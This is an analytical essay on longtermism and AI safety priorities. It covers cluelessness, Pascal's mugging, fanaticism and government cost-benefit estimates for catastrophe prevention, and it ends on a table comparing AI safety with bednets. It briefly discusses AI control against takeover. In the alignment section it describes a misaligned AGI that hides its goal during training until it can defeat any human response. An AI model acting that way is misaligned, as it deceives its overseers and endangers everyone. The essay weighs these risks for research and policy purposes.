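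DiGiovanni bases a much more general argument on this problem, which he calls unawareness. Some possible futures have never occurred to us, and we can picture the others only in outline. For example, the description "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the accessible universe. One person might consider the first four times as likely as the second, and another might think the reverse. DiGiovanni sees no way to show that either is right. We also can't treat the possibilities we know about as a fair sample of the rest, because we tend to notice those that interest us, that our friends discuss, or that make our plans look worthwhile.

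DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of every act's total consequences is that coarse.

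DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other, though we still have other reasons to be honest and compassionate. The conclusion applies to bednets as well as to AI safety, because saving a child also has effects that reach into the far future. A critic who wants to use the argument only against longtermism must explain why we may ignore the unknown effects of bednets. DiGiovanni says that if we may set aside the consequences we are clueless about, we should arguably favour causes that help people in the near term.

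Longtermists often reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, as in the shopping case. DiGiovanni answers that each discovery breaks this symmetry. If you learn that a campaign for digital minds could help AI take over, you should probably change your view of the dangers you haven't found yet, but it isn't clear by how much. He is right that not knowing whether unknown effects are good or bad doesn't make the two equally likely. But someone who has to act can reasonably ask what else to assume, and he doesn't offer a different probability.

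A harder objection is that we never foresee everything in ordinary life either, yet we usually aren't clueless about what to do. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary decisions involve causes we understand and have dealt with successfully before, and that we become clueless only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply written for an essay competition, objects that the boundary between these two kinds of decision is unclear. Another entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, accepts that cluelessness is a serious challenge but proposes starting with the reasons for and against particular acts instead of estimating total welfare.

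The weakest part of the argument is its rule for comparing acts. If an act has to look better on every reasonable estimate, one pessimistic estimate is enough to block it, so the result depends on which estimates count as reasonable. That choice seems almost as arbitrary as choosing a single number, which the rule was supposed to avoid. But rejecting the rule doesn't make anyone's best guess reliable. A longtermist who trusts her best guess should expect to revise it often and prefer plans she can stop if they do harm.

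### Whether AI safety work makes AI safer

AI safety is a good test of these worries because people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether some safety work reduces the danger. Research on getting AI systems to follow instructions reliably makes them less likely to do something their makers didn't intend, but it also makes them more useful, which can bring in customers and money for building more powerful systems. Advocacy can also backfire, because someone who hears that AI could give its owner enormous power may decide to build it first rather than slow down. Some critics suspect that both research and advocacy have already sped up AI development.

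Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, and a research programme would cut it to 9% if it had no effect on the speed of development. If the programme also brings powerful AI forward, the lost preparation time may raise the risk again, and a rise of one percentage point would cancel the whole benefit. To judge the programme, we would need to know the size of its intended effect, how much preparation time was lost, and how much that time would have reduced the risk.

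DiGiovanni works through a similar example, AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from taking over even if their goals conflict with ours. He estimates that the work might lower the chance that such systems take over and settle space by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one. It could raise the chance by helping developers build more powerful systems, by making AI companies complacent, or by drawing people away from better projects. He also estimates that it might lower the chance that benevolent humans settle space instead by up to half a point, or raise it by up to one point. He concludes that we can't say whether the work is better than doing nothing.

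He admits that he made up the numbers, so they illustrate how the sign of the effect could be unknown without showing that it is. The midpoint of his range for takeover is a reduction of half a point, so someone who acts on averages might reasonably go ahead. Whether the true range includes harm also depends on the project, and a general verdict on "AI safety" would hide differences between projects. A new training method that makes AI systems more capable could easily speed up development. A test that a company uses to decide when to hold back a dangerous system seems much less likely to do so, although the company could still become complacent when a system passes.

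### Aiming at something a few years away

Many longtermists reply that they don't need to predict the next million years. If a takeover could happen within a few years or decades and then last, preventing it would be enough to make a lasting difference. This is a strong reply to washout, because few human achievements are as hard to reverse as a takeover would be. Focusing on a nearer event also lets researchers learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with predictions about the distant future. For example, they can see within months whether a safety test catches dangerous behaviour.

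Choosing a nearer target only partly answers the other two worries. DiGiovanni says an intervention must be robust in two ways: the change it aims for must be good for the world, and it must bring about that change without causing greater harm elsewhere. A nearer target makes the second condition easier to check, but not always easy. For example, a safety programme might prevent a takeover but make a war between great powers more likely, and that war might involve new weapons of mass destruction.

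The first condition still depends on the far future. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether space settlement by humans would be better overall than settlement by misaligned AI. The humans in charge might be cruel, the AI might treat other beings well, and either might meet alien civilizations. This doubt seems too strong if the takeover would leave no conscious beings and human settlers would mostly have had good lives. But a longtermist still can't avoid long-range prediction just by choosing a nearby target, because she chose the target for what she expects to come after it.

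Someone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of people alive today doesn't have to make that comparison. But she still has to judge whether a particular project makes a takeover less likely, using the same disputed evidence as the longtermist.

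## Whether tiny chances of huge gains should decide what we do

A project can do more good than harm on average and still be almost certain to change nothing. In Tarsney's model, a $1 million grant raises civilization's chance of survival by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, yet it can do more expected good than public health spending because so many lives depend on the outcome. Many people who use expected value for everyday choices don't think anyone should give up a certain benefit for odds like these.

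### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, invented the standard example in 2007 and returned to it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger asks you for $5. He says that our world is a computer simulation, that he comes from outside it, and that he will use his powers to save an enormous number of people if you pay. Suppose he promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and you think there is a one in 10⁹⁰ chance that his story is true. The expected gain from paying is then ten billion lives. If you assign a lower probability, he can make up for it by promising to save more people.

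The improbability of complicated stories is not enough to reject the stranger's offer, because he can raise the number of lives he promises to save. Under a standard rule for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence, a hypothesis that takes k bits (ones and zeros) to specify gets a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. The stranger's story needs a second universe with its own laws and inhabitants. If it takes more than 332 bits, its probability is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and his offer is worth less than one life. But he can then promise to save a googolplex lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), which adds very few bits to the story.

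Yudkowsky worried more about what happens when we add up the expected value of an act over every such story than about the $5. If the promised gains grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum doesn't converge, and we can't rank acts by expected value. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* treats this as a separate problem from Pascal's wager because the mugger offers only finite rewards, while the wager offers an infinite reward for believing in God.

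### The devil's tickets

Fanaticism is the general view that implies you should pay the mugger. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain benefit. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die.

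Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

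Each swap looks like a bargain, but the whole series looks like madness. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must accept at least one of these:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness. Some last ticket really is better than the certain year.
- Timidity. Somewhere in the series, a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- Non-transitivity. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

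The argument starts from the certain year. Unless timidity is true, a big enough prize makes up for each small fall in probability, and enough small falls can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the final long shot is better than the certain year, as fanaticism claims.

Non-transitivity avoids both of the other results, but it has a serious problem. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, and also prefers the first ticket to the last, would pay the devil to return the first and then start again. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine this option in depth, and they find the other two troubling as well.

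### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is easier to believe than the alternatives. He gives little weight to the intuition that it is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If we tend to treat 1% as zero, our discomfort with acting on a one in a trillion chance is weak evidence against fanaticism.

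He uses a series of swaps like the devil's, with strangers' lives as the prizes, but admits that some readers would rather reject one of the swaps than accept fanaticism. He therefore adds arguments about what else people must believe if they reject fanaticism. Perhaps the most striking is that they must let the ranking of today's options depend on remote events that none of those options affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

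The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we only live once. Maximizing expected value makes sense for gambles we repeat, because the wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion gamble to pay off. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so their gambles can average out even if one person's don't. This reply doesn't suit galaxy-scale futures very well, because everyone who gambles on settling the Milky Way will lose if settlement turns out to be impossible.

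Fanaticism also has odd consequences. In the St Petersburg gamble, you have a half chance of winning 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Whatever you won, you would want to swap it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic faces gambles like this even if she rejects expected value theory.

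They also show, with weak further assumptions, that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize. This is awkward for longtermists, because a settled galaxy is finite. Wilkinson's main example is a donor whose $2,000 could save one life through bednets or pay for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might let happy minds exist forever. A consistent fanatic would prefer a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of this to a guaranteed 10⁴⁵ lives in the Milky Way. She might still work on AI safety, but her reason would be that survivors would have longer to look for infinite prizes, rather than the size of the galaxy.

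### Capping value or ignoring small chances

Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism can say that value has an upper limit. Suppose that n happy lives are worth

n ÷ (n + 10¹²)

so that no number of lives is ever worth more than 1. One life is worth about 10⁻¹². If you give the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻²⁰, his offer is worth at most 10⁻²⁰, or a hundred-millionth of a life, no matter how many people he promises to save.

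Under this particular cap, the galaxy is nearly irrelevant, since Newberry's 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way are worth only 1% more than his 10¹⁴ on Earth. But the cap doesn't defeat longtermism, because $100 spent on AI safety is still worth about 40 times as much as $100 spent on bednets if it has a 10⁻¹² chance of securing those 10¹⁴ lives.

The main problem with a cap is that the value of helping people depends on what has happened elsewhere. If 10²⁰ happy people have lived in distant galaxies, then under the same formula, saving a billion people here adds about 10⁻¹⁹ instead of 10⁻³. Surely saving them doesn't matter so much less because of strangers we could never meet. A cap also produces extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin. If it lands heads, the first bet gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the other gives you 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, you suffer for an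 hour with the first bet and for an hour and one second with the other. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the cap, you should take the first bet to avoid the extra second of suffering.

The other popular option is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simple version fails because we can divide any outcome into more detailed ones. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, and if the probability of each falls below the threshold, we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of what might happen, except to break ties. This lets us refuse the mugger, but under any threshold, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just short is no better than a chance of creating one life that just exceeds it, even if the two probabilities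 differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson answers the mugger by changing what we should believe, without changing our values. If X people exist, only a handful of them can decide what happens to all the rest. Before seeing any evidence, you should therefore put your chance of being one of the handful at roughly 1/X. The mugger's promise to save X lives is then worth about X × 1/X, or one life, so he gains nothing by making X bigger. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He thinks we need it alongside the penalty for complicated stories, since otherwise a very long list of such offers could still add up to an infinite expected value.

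The penalty seems to make people too stubborn. Suppose the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. No evidence a human brain could take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one, so you would have to keep believing that he won't save those people. A physicist would likewise have to reject a simple, well-tested theory if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the people in the Harry Potter books who don't notice magic.

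Multiplying the probability by the stakes resolves part of the problem. If the hole in the sky makes the mugger's story a billion times more likely, paying him is worth about a billion lives in expectation, which implies that you should hand over the $5 even though you are still sure he is lying. Yudkowsky found this a bit suspicious. If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, but he had no better rule and described the problem as wide open. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, recommends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalizing large stakes in this way doesn't rule out every long-shot gamble.

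### Why Yudkowsky says existential risk is different

Yudkowsky regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging", because people began to use it for any charity with very high stakes. He denies that it applies to work on existential risk, where he has in mind a future that depends on how the arrival of superintelligent AI goes. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and high stakes don't make a probability low. He puts the reachable universe at very roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, which is far smaller than a googolplex and which ordinary reasoning can handle. If we do live just before the event that decides what happens to the galaxies, we should expect to find plenty of reasonably likely ways to affect it, and need not rely on tiny chances.

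He argues that ordinary experience gives us enough evidence to overcome the leverage penalty. The penalty applies because it would be a remarkable coincidence to be among the 10¹¹ humans who decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and he puts the starting probability at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around the room should convince you that you live on Earth at this early date. Believing that you are one of perhaps 10,000 people who contribute substantially to a project that saves the galaxies is a small further step by comparison.

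This answer seems incomplete. Our surroundings show that we are among the first 10¹¹ or so people, but they would look the same if humanity were about to die out. Suppose we start with even odds between a history of 10¹¹ lives and one of 10⁸⁰. If we apply the penalty in full, learning that we are this early makes the long history 10⁶⁹ times less likely than the short one, as in the Doomsday Argument. The long history then adds only about 10¹¹ lives to the expected total. Someone who answers the Doomsday Argument by treating our existence as evidence of a large population can't also use the penalty to dismiss the mugger, because that answer cancels the penalty. Yudkowsky worried that his rule might have strange implications for this kind of reasoning.

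His first point doesn't depend on any of this. Whether AI safety is a long shot depends on the actual odds, and people who disagree about it often assume different odds.

### Three probabilities

One probability is that AI causes a catastrophe at all. Another is that everyone working to prevent it succeeds between them where humanity would otherwise have failed. A third is that one particular person makes the difference. The table gives all three, first on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures and then on more worrying ones, chosen only for illustration, in which 10,000 researchers together would prevent a tenth of catastrophes. (Current estimates of the first probability come in the next section.)

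| Event | Cautious figures | More worrying figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| A large joint effort prevents one | 1 in 100,000 (for $1 billion) | 1 in 100 (for 10,000 researchers) |
| One contribution prevents one | 1 in 10 billion (for $10,000) | 1 in a million (for one researcher) |

(Greaves and MacAskill attach the figure of one in ten billion to a $10 billion programme, but it follows from their earlier figure of $1 billion. With $10 billion, it would be one in 100 billion.)

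An AI catastrophe can be likely even if nothing you do affects it. So the small chance that your donation matters is not a reason to dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is not enough to justify the donation.

### Voting

The EA Forum entry compares work on such causes to voting, which people don't normally regard as fanatical. Suppose an election has ten million voters, and the margin without your vote is equally likely to be any number up to a million either way. Your vote then has about a one in two million chance of breaking a tie. If the better candidate would make each of 20 million residents $100 better off, electing that candidate is worth $2 billion. Your vote is therefore worth about $1,000 in expectation, which easily justifies spending an hour to cast it.

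Each vote has a tiny chance of mattering because the voters share a large effect. If everyone on one side stayed home, that side would certainly lose. In the more worrying figures for AI, small chances also combine into a large one, since 10,000 researchers who each have a one in a million chance of making a difference together have about a one in 100 chance. Pascal's mugging is different because even if 10,000 people each paid the stranger $5, the chance that he saved anyone would still be negligible.

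Ignoring small probabilities also causes a problem when many people each contribute a little. If each researcher ignores any chance below one in 100,000, none of the 10,000 takes part, and the world loses a one in 100 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Under the same rule, nobody in the voting example would vote to affect the result. We could apply the rule to whole groups instead, but then we would have to decide which group a donor belongs to, and almost any real cause passes the threshold if the group is large enough.

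The comparison with voting is imperfect. We know that an election will produce a winner, and past results give some idea of how close it will be, but nobody has comparable evidence about how often safety research prevents catastrophes. Voting also costs very little, whereas $10,000 given to AI safety could have saved two or three lives if spent on bednets instead.

### Greaves and MacAskill on fanaticism

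Greaves and MacAskill say that research on alternatives to fanaticism is at too early a stage to settle whether the worry about fanaticism defeats their argument. But they say early results, including the devil's trilemma, suggest that avoiding fanaticism may have unacceptable drawbacks.

They add that society may not need to be fanatical anyway. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and wearing a helmet or a seat belt for such trips isn't fanatical. The chance that $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe is ten times higher, even on their cautious figures. They find the case less clear for a single donor with a one in ten billion chance. Their nearest everyday example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. Still, they trust their judgement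 about society more than their intuitions about very small numbers, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine longtermism.

The helmet example shows that a one in a million chance can matter, but a cyclist gives up almost nothing by wearing a helmet. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 people. On the cautious figures, a society that spends the money on AI safety instead lets those people die for a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The expected value may still favor AI safety by a wide margin, but this looks much more like choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and a tiny chance of a far larger gain than like wearing a helmet.

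### When the argument needs tiny chances

The galaxy-scale argument also relies on the chance, not shown in the table, that the future will be enormous if we survive. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives requires only a one-in-a-trillion chance that people fill the Milky Way. On the pessimistic figures for AI, which they consider unreasonable, $1 billion has a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and AI safety still easily beats bednets on the main estimate. But the chance that the money both prevents a catastrophe and leads to a full galaxy is only one in 10²², about the same as the chance that the devil's last ticket works, so a longtermist who relies on these numbers is asking people to be fanatics.

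The longtermist argument does not always depend on tiny chances. If a joint effort has a one in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the survivors have a one in ten chance of lasting a million years on Earth, the chance of securing that future is one in 1,000. Governments plan for smaller risks than that. Anyone who gives galactic settlement a one in ten chance would get the same result for a galactic future, though few of the arguments for settlement justify so much confidence.

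The size of the galaxy therefore matters most to the comparison with bednets when safety work is very unlikely to succeed, or when even a long future on Earth is improbable. In those cases, a critic who rejects fanaticism has good reason to resist the argument. When the odds are better, 10¹⁴ lives on Earth are enough for AI safety to come out ahead, so longtermists don't need to count lives elsewhere in the galaxy.

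## The case for AI safety that does not need the far future

An AI catastrophe could kill all eight billion people now alive, and most of them would consider that reason enough to prevent it. But if later generations don't count, the benefits of safety work to people alive today must justify its cost. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the US government's ordinary rules for valuing lives already justify spending far more to reduce existential risk.

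By his account, US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save a citizen's life. There are about 330 million Americans, so a catastrophe that killed them all would be a loss of

330 million × $4 million ≈ $1,300 trillion

If the risk of extinction this century were one in six, which is Ord's estimate for all existential catastrophes, a 1% relative reduction in that risk would be worth about $2.2 trillion. Shulman thinks the government could achieve this for much less, and that the benefits would probably be over 1,000 times the cost.

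The argument uses the $1,300 trillion figure only to value small changes in risk, so it doesn't matter that nobody could pay the full amount. The bigger difficulty is that the calculation covers a century. Most of the Americans who would die in a catastrophe in 2100 haven't been born yet, so this version of the argument still relies partly on counting future people.

### Shulman and Thornley's ten-year calculation

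Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, look only ten years ahead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their estimates of its probability from Ord. Over the next century he gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

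1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though based on the road deaths they cite, it is closer to eight times.

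Ord's 10% estimate for AI includes takeovers that leave most people alive, so it overstates the risk of five billion deaths. His 3% estimate for pandemics understates that risk because it excludes pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity eventually recovers.

Government economists put a price on a lower risk of death by looking at what people pay for safer products and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose people will pay $700 on average to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Ten thousand people would then pay $7 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a central value of $11.8 million and a low value of about $7 million.

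Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI alignment and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then assume that the government pays at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount it by 7% a year:

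$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package passes even if we count only the years of life it saves for Americans alive in 2025, which make up about 80% of the total. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
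| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8 trillion | 20 |

The result depends mostly on how much the package cuts risk, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. To do that, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the total risk. To reach their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points, it would have to remove more than a quarter. But the calculation ignores smaller catastrophes and everyone outside the United States, so the package could be worth its cost even if it did less than they expect.

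### What the calculation implies for AI

Of about $320 billion in itemized costs, roughly $300 billion is for biosecurity, and up to $10 billion each is for reducing risks from AI and nuclear weapons. Shulman and Thornley also argue that the biosecurity measures would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics no worse than COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could therefore support most of the package.

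We can apply the same test to the AI spending alone. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the risk by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assumed that $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. If returns don't diminish, $10 billion would cut it by one in 10,000, more than six times the reduction needed.

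But their assumption covers the whole century, and the result depends heavily on when the catastrophe would happen. If it would come in 50 years rather than ten, the 7% discount reduces the benefit to about $4 billion, which no longer justifies the spending, though a 3% discount still would. A longtermist who gives distant lives their full weight reaches the same conclusion at either date. The argument from people alive now is much stronger if AI is dangerous soon, partly because of discounting and partly because fewer of today's people will be alive later.

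Ord gets his 10% by giving even odds that someone builds human-level AGI by 2120, and then a one in five chance that an existential catastrophe follows. In 2022 Joseph Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. In a survey that year, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Shulman and Thornley's dates are closer to those of Carlsmith and the survey, but their risk estimate is closer to Ord's.

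These estimates are at least four years old, and AI was already progressing faster than forecast when they were made. In June 2022, AI systems scored outside forecasters' 90% range on two of four benchmarks, less than a year after the forecasts. The estimated dates may well be too late, which would strengthen the case based on people alive today. They are also imprecise, since researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different dates when a question was worded slightly differently.

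The main reason to expect a catastrophe is that the alignment problem remains unsolved. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some kinds of output, but the system may learn a different goal that earns the same reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the model still played skilfully, but the goal it had learned turned out to be going as far right as it could. Shulman and Thornley worry that a powerful AGI with the wrong goal would behave well in training and hide that goal until AI systems could defeat any human response. Competition increases the risk, because the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one who most underestimates the danger.

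### Why the longtermist argument "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument to set policy, because it demands far too much. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $7 million, a government should be willing to pay $700 trillion for that reduction, several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists not to combine their own estimates of future lives with the government's price for a life.

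They also describe what such a government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to avoid any technology that carried even a slight existential risk. It could build isolated, self-sustaining underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, many kinds of medical care, and funding for parks, art and sport. Citizens might also wait longer for new medicines. Shulman and Thornley call this democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

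This objection applies to only one use of longtermism, since private donors don't need voters' support, and it doesn't show that any premise is false. It also depends on how much voters care about the distant future, which can change. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted participants to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked participants to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

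Shulman and Thornley would let governments act on that concern to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for people alive today. Longtermists would then have to persuade the public before public money went to these projects.

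Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the best ways of reducing existential risk and the remaining options would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Suppose also that safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

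But a quarter of a point matters to longtermists, since on the restricted estimate it is worth 250 billion lives. A better reason for them to accept the limit is that asking for more would probably get them less. Shulman and Thornley fear that people would stop listening to longtermists who pressed for heavy sacrifices. So they want longtermists to commit to the compromise in private as well as in public, even after governments have funded everything that passes the test.

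### People who set longtermism aside

Nanda (2022) was working full-time on AI safety when he wrote in *Post 45*, and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, gives people alive today more weight than distant generations, and doesn't really identify as a longtermist. Yet he thinks these disagreements with longtermism make no important difference to what he should do. He considers at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in his lifetime, or a 0.1% chance that a pathogen does, enough to justify working on the problem. He put the risk from AI at probably 10% to 20%.

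Nanda compares this with aviation, where people insist on a failure rate far below 0.1% without any theory of expected value. The comparison explains why a 1% risk of extinction is intolerable, but it doesn't show that another researcher or another million dollars would reduce the risk, and he offers no estimate of that. He allows that the moral claims he sets aside may matter much more for someone who thinks the risk is much lower than he does.

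Scott Alexander's objection in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) is mainly about persuasion. He complains that people often introduce the danger of AI by asking whether we should care about our descendants in the year 30,000. He cites a report by Ajeya Cotra that gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and notes that others, such as Yudkowsky, expect it sooner. On those timelines, he says, AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and a listener can care about this without accepting any controversial philosophy.

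Alexander doesn't reject longtermism. He calls it an interesting philosophy and says that philosophers who are really motivated by it should say so. He later wrote in an exchange that his own longtermism, such as it is, rests on the intuition that extinction would be extra bad even compared with many billions of deaths. He thinks longtermists and thoughtful people who look only a century ahead rarely disagree in practice, because both expect AI to transform the world within that time.

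MacAskill replied that this agreement is fragile. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave, whereas longtermists would look for the next best way to help the future. He also doubted that the more alarming message is more popular. In tests of messages on the educated public, longtermism and existential risk did about equally well, and people ranked AI near the bottom of a list of dangers that governments should prepare for. He wrote this in 2022, so the public's view of AI may have changed, but his worry about people's motives doesn't depend on public opinion.

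Fear of death is also a weak motive for safety work. Suppose a researcher has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If a life is valued at $11.8 million, the improvement in her own chance of survival is worth $11.80 to her, while the benefit to all Americans together is worth about $3.9 billion. Because her own share is so small, she would find a more enjoyable way to spend her time if she cared only about herself. Shulman and Thornley recognize this problem and think longtermists are well placed to solve it, because they are willing to make sacrifices for other people. The case from present lives can therefore be sound even if most of the people who act on it have wider moral concerns.

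It is unclear how many safety researchers share Nanda's outlook. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* (2025) argues that people can make existential risk a top priority without longtermism, though they probably need it to put a high priority on improving the far future rather than just ensuring there is one. A commenter replied that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the influential technical researchers in AI safety. The post's author agreed that it had motivated many people, but saw perhaps a 10% to 40% chance that it had also driven away others who would have done useful work. Neither cited a survey. Even if the commenter is right, a researcher who entered the field because of longtermist writing may have stayed because she now expects AI within her own lifetime.

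### The comparison with bednets

A project can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice for a donor. The US government will pay $7 million or more to save an American life, while a donor can save a child from malaria for about $4,000 by funding bednets. If Shulman and Thornley's package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide in expectation. That works out to $80,000 per life, which is far less than the US government will pay but twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

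Thornley himself draws this conclusion. In the discussion of *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, he wrote that saving a present person would cost about $9,000 on the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman, and that the same money would save about two people from malaria. Dividing $400 billion by 0.5% of nine billion people gives roughly his figure, which assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. If it killed five billion, the cost would be $16,000.

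Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong. They calculated that a safety effort as large as the Manhattan Project, which cost $26 billion in today's money, would save present people for $325 each if it reduced the risk by one percentage point. But the commenter chose one percentage point only because it seemed pessimistic. Thornley's $400 billion isn't an estimate for AI safety either, because most of it goes to biosecurity.

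The next table shows the cost of saving the life of one person alive today through AI safety, assuming a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The rows are different chances of catastrophe, and the columns are the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | $1 billion prevents 1% | $1 billion prevents 0.1% | $1 billion prevents 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
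| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
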